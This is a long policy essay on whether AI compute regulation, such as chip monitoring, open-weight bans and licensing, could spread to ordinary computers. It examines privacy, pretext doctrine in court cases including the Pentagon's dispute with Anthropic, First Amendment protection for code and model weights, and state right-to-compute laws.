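Cold medicine is a better comparison for that situation. Pseudoephedrine clears a blocked nose, but people can also make methamphetamine from it. Since 2006, Americans have had to show identification and sign a logbook to buy it, and federal law limits how much each person can buy. Many manufacturers switched to phenylephrine, which can't be used to make methamphetamine. In 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously that phenylephrine taken by mouth doesn't work as a decongestant.

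Drug control therefore did extend to an ordinary product that millions of people used lawfully. The result was nothing like a dystopia, which supports Alexander's view. But the government got a record of the buyers, and many customers ended up with a medicine that didn't work. Redesigned chips could similarly fail their users if the redesign also slowed other programs.

### Who could see what people do with AI?

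The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses less on home computers than on the data centers people would have to use instead. Plan A would give government monitors physical access to nearly all AI computing. The monitors could read unencrypted data through optical taps, which copy the signal in a fiber-optic cable. The planners expect most of the economy to run on AI by then, so the critic compares this access to letting the government see every file on a person's computer.

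The plan does include "zero data retention", under which companies don't store what users type. But the critic points out that it reserves full protection for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about a millionth of the total. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic form, and up to 100 billion would have none. The fully protected chips could run only relatively weak models.

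Alexander replies that people already live with this kind of surveillance. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police. Alexander argues that Plan A is the only likely way to end such monitoring because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. That argument is fair for consumer AI, but it doesn't cover the businesses, political campaigns and engineers whose work would run on the other chips.

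A commenter under the critique also says that the US government can currently demand recorded conversations from a company if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but would have to lie to the company about its reasons to get other conversations. Access to the hardware would remove this practical check, because officials would no longer need the company's cooperation.

The critic's charge that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the monitoring is convincing because they would have reason to hold each other to the monitoring but not to the privacy rules. If China blocked the inspectors, the United States would notice and could retaliate by shutting down Chinese chips, but neither government would have a reason to object if both started storing private conversations. Another commenter makes the broader point that governments carrying out any plan that spreads power could choose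 a similar plan that keeps the power for themselves.

Other commenters are more hopeful. Plan A would leave many companies in several countries with similar models, so privacy might be one of the few ways they could compete. European governments might also insist on strict audits of any AI that handled their secrets. These pressures could help, but they depend on what companies and governments would want, whereas the plan enforces its chip limits with inspectors and shutdown switches.

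### Would the plan work without the ban on open weights?

Running an open-weight model on a home computer is the obvious way to avoid a monitored data center, and Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander stresses that nobody would search home computers for existing models. He also thinks the ban might change little, because recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train and companies may not give away one that costs $10 billion.

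The plan would replace open weights with a requirement that companies publish their research, so that any company with enough computing power could build a comparable model. This would prevent one firm from controlling AI, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to keep medical questions or a business plan off other people's computers. Smaller companies would also lose the ability to run open-weight models on servers they control.

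When the critic raised these losses, a member of the AI Futures Project conceded that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and with much more private use. So slowing the race between the two countries doesn't depend on the ban, which has the separate purpose of keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and other criminals.

Dropping it would carry a risk. Another commenter predicted that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, and a planner agreed that this would probably happen eventually but hoped better defenses would prevent the worst outcomes. The concession came in what its writer called a quick late-night reply, so it is weaker evidence of what the group would support than a revised plan would be.

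Both sides of that discussion doubted that strong open-weight models would survive anyway. The critic expected a ban to come far too early, with very bad effects on AI safety, but saw no reason to stop defending the models. The critic's argument was the same as one for strong encryption, that even people who never use it benefit when enough others do, because private computing then doesn't look suspicious and stays available to anyone who later needs it.

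### Stopping all progress, or removing the chips

The AI Futures Project also describes an indefinite halt, called Plan S, in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress is at least ten times slower. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favorable review on LessWrong, the reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough. The reviewer expects such a slowdown to require "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because the line between acceptable and forbidden research would be much less clear than for cloning.

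Krueger's proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain would rely less on watching researchers. Its effect on home computers would depend on which parts of the chain governments closed. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for AI chips, gaming cards and many phones, and it used the same manufacturing process for Nvidia's H100 AI chip and RTX 4090 gaming card. Closing its most advanced factories would stop production of all three kinds of processor. Governments could instead stop only the production of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips but not in phones or gaming cards. People could then still buy new laptops, but gaming cards would keep getting faster and could partly replace the missing AI chips.

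The broader version is more effective because it would stop home computers from getting faster, but that would also harm everyone who uses one. If home computers stopped improving and research ran at a tenth of its old pace, a single card would need about 78 years to catch up instead of 19. People could keep the machines they owned but would struggle to replace them, and one person discussing a similar plan imagined a 2040 in which people had learned to live without computers.

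Ending chip production would also make the remaining AI chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would fall further behind the legal data centers every year. If the world had stopped making chips, the same stock might give its owner a real advantage, so governments would have a stronger reason to search for it.

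## Is there evidence of a hidden motive?

There is very little evidence that anyone promotes AI rules in order to restrict ordinary computers. Money and politics have clearly influenced AI policy, and in August 2026 a federal judge found that the Pentagon's stated reason for blacklisting an AI company looked like a pretext for punishing a critic, but that is a different motive from restricting computing.

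### The accusations and who makes them

The best-known accusation comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, reports his claim that big companies "want a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers". Andreessen added that they were lobbying for protection from open-source AI as well as from startups. A spokesperson for his firm declined to say which companies he meant.

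Andreessen took his argument from the economist Bruce Yandle. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle observed that both groups supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists objected to the drinking, while bootleggers wanted to sell illegal liquor without competition. Yandle concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from rivals, and that they are most likely to get it when the law addresses a real public concern. Regulators go along because simple, uniform rules are cheap to enforce and leave them fewer chances to make mistakes.

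In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, the Baptists sincerely believe the reasons they give. Even if the theory fits AI policy perfectly, it shows only that some supporters of a rule have a second reason for wanting it. The bootleggers did not want to stop anyone from drinking. Similarly, an AI company that wanted a cartel would worry about rival companies and open-weight models, and would care about home computers only because people can run those models on them.

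In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the claim, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks repeated it in August 2026 on "All In", a podcast he cohosts. On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from "multiple people I trust" that Amodei thought Anthropic might someday be the world's only private company (Fortune, 2026). Baker's account is hearsay, and it concerns corporate power more than restrictions on computing.

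It is harder to find a prominent person who accuses officials of wanting to control computing itself. Andreessen came close when he said that policymakers in Washington were trying to work out how to ban open-source AI. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, warned in a 2023 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front that AI policy "threatens to devolve into an all-out war on computation". His warning was mainly about the effects of policy, though it is easy to misread as an accusation about motives. "Devolve" describes where a policy is heading, whatever policymakers intend. Thierer argued that they might replace a hypothetical danger from AI with a real one from government control, when less destructive options existed.

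Critics also accuse safety advocates of understating their aims. An a16z essay argues that advocacy groups "speak the language of public protection" while helping the biggest companies keep their position, though it accepts that the idealists among them are sincere. Some online critics of Plan A went further and assumed it was written by people who would happily concentrate enormous power to prevent an AI takeover.

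### How courts test for pretext

The leading American case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The US Supreme Court rejected this explanation by five votes to four.

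Schwartz and Hayes (2019), in *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census*, a legal summary written for Congress, report that Ross started work on the citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. They say his department then went "to great lengths" to get the Justice Department to request it.

Courts normally accept an agency's stated reason, and look beyond the agency's own record only after a strong showing of bad faith. In its 2019 ruling on the census citizenship question, the Supreme Court also accepted that an agency will typically have "both stated and unstated reasons" (quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross lost that case because his only stated reason seemed contrived. Under this standard, an official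 who sincerely fears AI and also enjoys fighting technology companies has not used a pretext.

The court sent the decision back to Ross, who could still have added the question to the census by giving an honest reason, but the government gave up because the forms were due at the printer. A finding of pretext might therefore help critics of AI rules less than they hope, since the government could reissue the same rule with a better explanation.

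The test also can't be used against a law passed by Congress or a state legislature, because it comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. Export law exempts the AI chip controls from most of that act, including its provisions on court review, so a lawsuit alleging a hidden motive behind those controls would need a different legal basis, such as a constitutional claim.

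### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The census test came up again in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude on the grounds that the model was essential to national security.

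Amodei publicly refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on one of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. Applying the census case, Lin also found that the official reasons appeared pretextual, and the evidence was unusually detailed:

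- Officials prepared the factual case for the designation one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.
- Federal agencies had worked with Anthropic for years without recording a single supply-chain concern, and the Pentagon had given it a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks.
- On March 17 Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, no longer made that claim.
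- The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. But in September a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked on October 13 for the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

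Lin's account of the motive is hard to dismiss, because an official who feared sabotage would not have been finishing a contract with the suspected saboteur. Still, the appeals court may be right that a supplier's restrictions are a real military problem, even if the officials were also angry. Judges considering largely the same events disagreed about how far to trust the government on national security, and that question will often arise when people suspect that an AI policy is a pretext.

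The government was objecting to limits on what it could do with an AI model, and neither ruling concerns a restriction on computing. The episode is better evidence for scope creep, since it suggests that officials may use a security power to settle a political quarrel. It also fits poorly with Sacks's theory, because any strategy Anthropic had for capturing the government was going badly.

### Documents and admissions

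In the accusations described above, Andreessen, Sacks and a16z don't quote any private document that contradicts the public case, as the FBI's 1993 briefing on encryption did. Their not having one is only mildly reassuring, since it took two years and a freedom-of-information request to make that briefing public. The Anthropic lawsuit made the private emails between Michael and Amodei public within months. Those negotiations were respectful, and Lin relied largely on what officials had said and done in public to infer that they wanted to make an example of the company.

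The closest thing to an admission comes from a member of the AI Futures Project who was defending Plan A against the charge of seeking power. The member conceded that the stereotype "has some basis in reality", because some past proposals from safety advocates involved concentrating power to stop dangerous AI, and considered the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI "basically that or worse".

This supports critics who distrust the movement's politics, but it doesn't mention any particular proposal, and the power it refers to is control over advanced AI. Advocates who want to limit consumer hardware have mostly said so publicly, as the draft treaty and Plan A show. Some people may still support a mild law in public while privately hoping for a much stricter one, but it is hard to accuse Plan A's writers of this because they published the stricter version on a website.

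### Whether sponsors accept narrower wording

Sponsors of the main AI proposals have generally tried to keep home computers out of them. If home computers were their real target, they would have fought hardest to keep them in. California legislators removed the clause in SB 1047 that would have covered ever cheaper models, and added a $100 million cost test. Representative Huizenga's amendment to the Chip Security Act removed gaming cards. The European Commission raised its lowest threshold tenfold after consulting developers.

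Some of these concessions probably came from industry pressure, and a sponsor can accept part of what they want now and seek the rest later. Huizenga also left the Commerce Department some room to require features that limit what a chip can do. Even so, this is clearly different from 1997, when the FBI wanted access to all encryption and would have gained nothing from a bill that exempted the products most people used.

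### Whether the same people seek other limits on computing

Someone who wanted to control computers in general would presumably seek that control outside AI too. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley fit this pattern better than most. In 2023 they proposed requiring licenses for the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which Thierer saw as an escalation of the "war on computation". Three years earlier, both had sponsored the EARN IT Act, a bill against online child abuse that civil-liberties groups expected to push companies away from strong encryption.

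The same two senators backed the EARN IT Act, which was aimed at online services, and the AI plan, which is aimed at developers. That overlap is relevant, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the senators distrust large technology companies and are willing to regulate them.

Scott Wiener's legislative record is evidence against a hidden motive. He wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and both bills included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and small companies more access to computing power. A legislator who opposed general-purpose computing would be unlikely to propose that.

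### Who gains money or power

Andreessen had some grounds for suspicion in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. An established company can usually afford a license more easily than a startup can.

The large AI companies were less enthusiastic about regulation when California considered a specific bill, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did a16z. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. Most of the companies accused of using regulation to protect themselves from competition therefore lobbied against this bill.

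Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. The law's heavier duties apply to large developers, including Anthropic, but not to the startups critics accuse it of trying to crush. The critics' better argument is that Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains from anything that discourages free open-weight ones. It also supports strict controls on chip sales to China, where many of those open models come from.

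Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated beliefs would lead it to support the same policies, so it is hard to tell which one motivates it. Amodei's record is slight evidence that the beliefs are sincere, because he co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, while working at Google and five years before Anthropic existed. Profit is an even weaker explanation for the position of MIRI, a nonprofit whose proposed treaty would stop AI companies from training new frontier models.

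The overnight order against Claude Fable shows how much power officials gain from AI rules. That power gives them a reason to keep such rules, but it is weak evidence of why they adopted them.

### Whether controls end when their reason does

A control that outlasts its stated purpose probably serves another one. Most of the older computer controls don't show this sign of a hidden motive, though officials were slow to relax them. Officials kept raising the export limit on fast computers as ordinary machines improved, and they eventually dropped the key recovery condition on encryption. The block on Claude Fable ended within weeks. California's and New York's laws on frontier models are too new to judge.

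The evidence of a hidden motive is strongest for the designation of Anthropic. The Pentagon's original risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic could still access Claude after delivering it. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic had no such access and that its technology was no riskier than any comparable model. It still defended the designation, arguing that it could not trust the company.

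### The same questions for the other side

Opponents of AI rules also have interests that they don't always mention. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and cryptocurrency, and when he attacked the "cartel" he sat on the board of Meta, which was about to release the weights of its Llama 2 model openly. His firm openly says its political program defends startups. In 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in backing a campaign group with more than $100 million, whose first announced target was the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Andreessen is a bootlegger by the standard he applies to others, though that doesn't make him wrong.

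Chip sellers have a financial interest in selling more chips. The closest thing to a damaging admission from either side is Nvidia's private view that chip tracking was feasible, which only Representative Foster has reported.

The campaign for a "right to compute" would limit the government's power to restrict lawful computing. Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes a small movement in the states "to flip the script on AI regulation", and the campaigners are open about that aim. The law's sponsor, state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had worked on digital privacy laws and on a 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency miners. Keith Ammon, who sponsored a similar bill in New Hampshire, was also behind that state's law allowing public money to be invested in bitcoin. These records suggest that both legislators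 have consistent beliefs and are friendly with the cryptocurrency business.

Barkley and Chinault, who promote these laws for the Abundance Institute, have also spent years at organizations that favor light regulation. Their example of the danger is a family that needs special approval to run its home server. They claim that SB 1047 "moved in this direction", although the bill's cost test excluded any such family. They object mainly to the precedent, so their opposition doesn't depend on whom the bill actually covered.

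A law that protected only personal devices would be enough for the family with the server, but the campaign also wants to protect cloud systems and business software, which Barkley and Chinault list. Owners of large data centers could therefore benefit much more than families. If the sponsor of an AI rule refused a narrower version, that would be evidence of a hidden motive. The same standard should apply here, but the evidence is only slight because the campaigners state their broader goal openly. Barkley and Chinault don't discuss in their article who funds the campaign. If chip sellers, data-center companies or cryptocurrency miners were paying for it, that would be evidence of a commercial interest, though not of insincerity.

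### Limits that have nothing to do with AI risk

Some of the broadest rules for ordinary computers come from policies that aren't about AI. In October 2025, two weeks after signing the AI law SB 53, Governor Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act. From January 2027, the act as signed requires operating system makers to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to pass an age bracket to apps that request it. It covers computers, phones and "any other general purpose computing device".

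This rule applies to home computers much more directly than anything in SB 53, which affects a handful of companies. The burden on each user is small, because nobody has to show identification and a parent can type in a child's age. But the definition of an operating system provider has no exemption for volunteers, so someone who maintains a free version of Linux in their spare time could in principle face penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child. The rule's stated purpose is to protect children online, which is unrelated to the danger of advanced AI.

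Manufacturers impose limits too. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android devices would eventually install apps only from developers who had verified their identity, citing fraud and malware. One Astral Codex Ten reader dreads laptop chips being altered so that they can't train AI. That reader already avoids Nvidia's cards because of the limiter on cryptocurrency mining, and uses Linux instead of Windows.

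Child safety or fraud prevention would be a more useful pretext than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for controlling what people run on their own machines. Rules made for those reasons apply to ordinary devices immediately, while gaming cards would take decades to reach the threshold.

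## Does the law protect a right to own and use computers?

American law protects writing and sharing programs much more strongly than owning the computers that run them. The protection for programs comes from the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and a few court rulings between 1996 and 2001. Since 2025, several states have considered "right to compute" laws, which would protect ownership too. These laws can restrain a city or a state agency, but they can't stop a federal chip rule or a treaty.

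### Three lawsuits over encryption

Phil Karn, an engineer, sued over a 1994 ruling that a diskette of encryption programs needed an export license, although the same programs printed in a book didn't. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code was speech but upheld the rule because the government objected to what the diskette could do, not to any idea on it. Karn argued that foreigners could already get the code, but Richey refused to second-guess the President on national security and noted that Karn had no evidence that the government's stated motive was "a pretense".

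In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question, because responsibility for the encryption export rules had just moved to another department. In 2000 the government lifted the controls on public source code, and Karn, who had got what he wanted, let the case end. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), he calls this "not as satisfying as actually winning in court".

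Daniel Bernstein had more success, for a while. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four pages. Another program turns source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish the source code and, at first, the paper explaining it.

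The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning people had to get permission before they spoke. Courts distrust prior restraints unless officials have clear criteria and short deadlines, and applicants can quickly go to court. Under the encryption rules, officials had 90 days to decide or to pass an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

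Bernstein didn't have to prove a hidden motive, because all three judges, including the dissenter, agreed that a licensing rule's purpose doesn't matter when a court decides whether the rule is a prior restraint. This could help critics of AI rules, who have very little evidence of motive, but only if the thing they need a license for is speech. The dissenting judge thought source code mostly wasn't speech. He saw it as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people who wanted it had no interest in discussing it.

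The ruling has no legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it four months later, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The larger panel never did, because the government relaxed the rules first. In 2002 a government lawyer promised the trial court that officials would not enforce several of the remaining rules, and a year later the judge dismissed the case. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) describes this as "strategic amelioration", in which the government softened a rule whenever a court seemed about to strike it down.

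The leading case on whether the First Amendment protects source code is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The appeals court held that source code is protected, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read. It also said that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard.

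### What "narrowly tailored" means

The government won the next big case, *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Film studios had sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Posting it broke section 1201, the ban on tools for bypassing digital locks. The federal appeals court in New York agreed with Corley that programs can be speech, just as a recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven. But unlike a recipe, a program can act at a single click, without anyone reading it. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and upheld the order that banned Corley from posting it.

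How hard a rule is to defend depends on what it restricts:

| What the rule does | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Restricts what a program does, and speech only incidentally | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no burden on "substantially more speech than is necessary" |
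| Requires permission before publication | Limits on officials' discretion, a short deadline and prompt review by a court |
| Restricts property but not speech | A reasonable connection between the rule and its purpose |

Lawyers use "narrowly tailored" for both of the first two rows, but it means something much stricter in the first. In *Corley*, the government could have prosecuted people who copied films illegally instead of banning DeCSS. Under the strict test, the court might well have struck down the ban because of that alternative, but it applied the looser test, which didn't require the government to choose the least restrictive option.

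### Are model weights speech?

No court seems to have decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the most detailed case that it usually isn't. Programmers exchange ideas by reading each other's source code, but even an expert can't read a list of weights. Researchers can learn something by analyzing weights, but Rozenshtein responds with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

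Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree, and compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. That overstates the ruling, in which Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code because Snuffle didn't involve any. The judges in *Corley* thought a novel written in ones and zeros would be as well protected as one in English. Weights differ from a novel, but comparing them to object code supports Mark and Scher's position less than they suggest.

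Comparing weights to object code also creates a problem for the government. American export rules can treat showing source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they exclude object code, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on Claude Fable. If the government persuades a court that weights are like object code, it might avoid the First Amendment but find it harder to argue that a company "exports" its weights by giving them to a foreign employee in California.

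The better argument for protecting weights is based on the rights of the people who use them. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't justify banning a video game by pointing out that nobody reads its object code, since people have a right to play the game. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's answers are speech, though a court doubted this in an early ruling. If TechFreedom is right, taking away the weights could also take away answers people have a right to read. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise holds that the First Amendment limits the government's power over publishing and using open models.

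Rozenshtein replies that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. This is a weak answer for anyone who wants privacy, and it has looked weaker since the 18-day block on Claude Fable.

Even if courts accept that weights are speech, they might still uphold restrictions on them. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, which discusses recent attempts to claim First Amendment protection for models, points out that "a lot of things that we regulate these days are speech". *Corley* is a discouraging precedent for open-weight developers because the judges upheld the ban partly on the grounds that anyone could copy DeCSS around the world in moments, which is also true of weights. A government with good evidence that a model helped people make biological weapons would also have a far more serious interest to defend than DVD sales.

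Whether weights count as speech would matter more if the government acted without a clear procedure. Suppose the Commerce Department sent a developer a letter the night before a release, requiring a license but setting no deadline for deciding whether to grant it. If weights are speech, the reasoning in *Bernstein* counts strongly against such a letter. If they aren't, the developer would have to rely on other laws, and export law gives companies few ways to challenge the department. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releases would probably survive in court even if weights are speech, as long as it had proper safeguards.

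### Why hardware gets less protection

Mark and Scher place hardware entirely outside the First Amendment. Fletcher's opinion gives them some support through a comparison with building permits. Courts won't strike down a whole permit law in advance just because a city could use it to punish a newspaper that wants to build a printing plant, since most building permits have nothing to do with speech. Most licenses for AI chips would also have nothing to do with speech.

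The Supreme Court has sometimes protected the materials that speakers need. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, because the tax singled out the press. A chip owner could try the same argument against a rule that applied only to chips running language models. The argument would be much harder to make against a limit on every chip above a certain speed, including chips used to forecast the weather.

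Without a speech claim, a court would judge the owner's case by the test in the last row of the table. Richey applied that test to Karn's claim that the rule was arbitrary, and rejected the claim because controlling the diskette was a rational way to keep encryption from foreign powers. Governments rarely lose under this test. If Congress adopted the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty, American courts would probably uphold it.

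American courts would be much more likely to strike down the treaty's limits on research than its limits on hardware. Mark and Scher, one of whom works at MIRI, expect courts to treat a system for classifying AI research as the most suspect kind of prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. The treaty's drafters wanted to restrict research partly so that governments wouldn't have to restrict home computers, but courts might strike down the research limits and leave the hardware limits in place.

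### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) tries to give computer owners the kind of protection that speakers have. Under section 3, the government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines a compelling interest as one that less restrictive means can't achieve, so it applies roughly the strictest test in the table to property.

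The section protects use "for lawful purposes", but the legislature decides what is lawful. If it made training a very large model a crime, a court would have to decide whether the act still protected people who wanted to train one. The section also describes restrictions as infringing "fundamental rights to property and free expression", but it is unclear whether every restriction counts as an infringement or whether an owner has to prove one first.

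Section 7 defines computational resources as "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure" that help anyone compute, store or send information, whether digital or analog. Read literally, this covers an abacus as well as a laptop, a phone network or a billion-dollar data center. "Government actions" include permits and administrative practices as well as laws. A public school that bans phones in class restricts how their owners normally use them, so a parent could ask a court to apply the strict test. The school would probably win, but it would have to defend a rule that few people consider an attack on computing.

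The act lists four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes
- preventing or stopping nuisances caused by data centers

The list is open-ended, so the state could argue that preventing a biological attack is also a compelling interest. Section 4 requires the risk management policy, but the operator can write it after switching the system on. According to the bill's original title, it would have required "shutdown capabilities" instead. Section 5 leaves copyright law unchanged, so the act does nothing about the digital locks that Doctorow complained about.

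The act also doesn't restrict the federal government. It applies only to the state of Montana and its counties, cities and other local bodies, and under section 6 it does not "preempt federal laws". It couldn't do so anyway, because the US Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. If Congress required trackers in gaming graphics cards, or carried out a treaty that capped home computers, a Montanan could not use the act to block either one. Montana officials might cite it as a reason not to help, but federal agents could enforce the rule themselves.

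Even within Montana, the act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or pass a conflicting law. The legislature wrote in the act that the Montana constitution's guarantees of property and expression already include the right, but the state's courts decide whether that is so. If they agreed, the right would be much harder to remove.

### How other states have responded

Arizona has a narrower law that stops cities and counties from restricting the use of computing power in people's homes. It protects the family and its home server more directly than Montana's act does, but only from local governments.

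A proposed amendment would have put the right in New Hampshire's constitution, where an ordinary law could not override it. The House killed the amendment by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026). The House unanimously passed HB 1124, a bill much like Montana's, but in May the Senate sent it for further study instead of passing it. *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), a page on the New Hampshire bill-tracking site Citizens Count, lists the bill as not having become law.

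In spring 2026, Barkley and Chinault listed similar bills in Ohio (HB 392) and South Carolina (H. 4657) as introduced but not passed. Ohio's bill will expire with the legislature's two-year session at the end of 2026 unless it passes by then.

### The arguments over these laws

Supporters mainly want to shift the burden of proof to the government. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, published its own version in August 2025. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from its lobbying arm, argues that the government should have to show that a restriction is needed, rather than citizens having to persuade an agency that a technology is lawful. This would be a real change for owners, given how little the government has to show under the last row of the table. Barkley and Chinault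 are therefore right to reject the objection that the Constitution already protects computing well enough.

An opponent could object that these laws address no actual harm. Montana's preamble mentions restrictions that governments "increasingly propose", but names none that they adopted. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Barkley gives examples including internet identity checks in Britain and China, and President Biden's order on AI. But these were all foreign or federal, so a state law couldn't have stopped them. California's Digital Age Assurance Act would be a better example, because it is a state law that applies to ordinary computers. Barkley also argues that waiting until everyone fully understands a technology would leave people unprotected for years. That is a reasonable case for acting early, although a state law wouldn't protect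 people from federal restrictions.

The laws may also do more for data centers than for homes. A county's limit on a data center's water or electricity use might have to pass the strict test. ALEC Action replies that HB 1124 explicitly allowed governments to deal with nuisances from data centers. This would help against constant noise, but higher electricity bills across the region are not obviously a legal nuisance.

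Ordinary safety rules could also face legal challenges. If Montana copied California's SB 53, a developer might sue, arguing that having to publish a safety framework restricts the use of its computers. Barkley answers that the state can still regulate when it has a good enough reason, and that it should punish harmful conduct instead of limiting what tools can do. Punishing conduct works fairly well for fraud, because the police can act afterwards, but badly for the disasters that worry AI safety advocates, because there may be nobody left to compensate and little point in punishing anyone.

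Montana's judges would determine how much of an obstacle the strict test is. Barkley and Chinault, writing roughly a year after the act passed, mention no case in which anyone had used it.

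## How can an AI rule be written so that it does not spread to ordinary computing?

Right-to-compute laws can't restrain Congress, and courts rarely strike down limits on hardware, so most of the protection for home computers has to come from the wording of the AI rule. Careful wording can exempt them as long as dangerous training needs equipment that people don't have at home. After that, legislators would have to give up either the exemption or the purpose of the rule.

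In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails. They said governments should exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the rules, protect privacy, control hardware only to prevent harms too large to compensate for afterward, review the controls at least once a year, and write limits on officials' powers into law. Researchers have since suggested other ways to decide whom a rule covers and examined more closely why well-meant limits go wrong.

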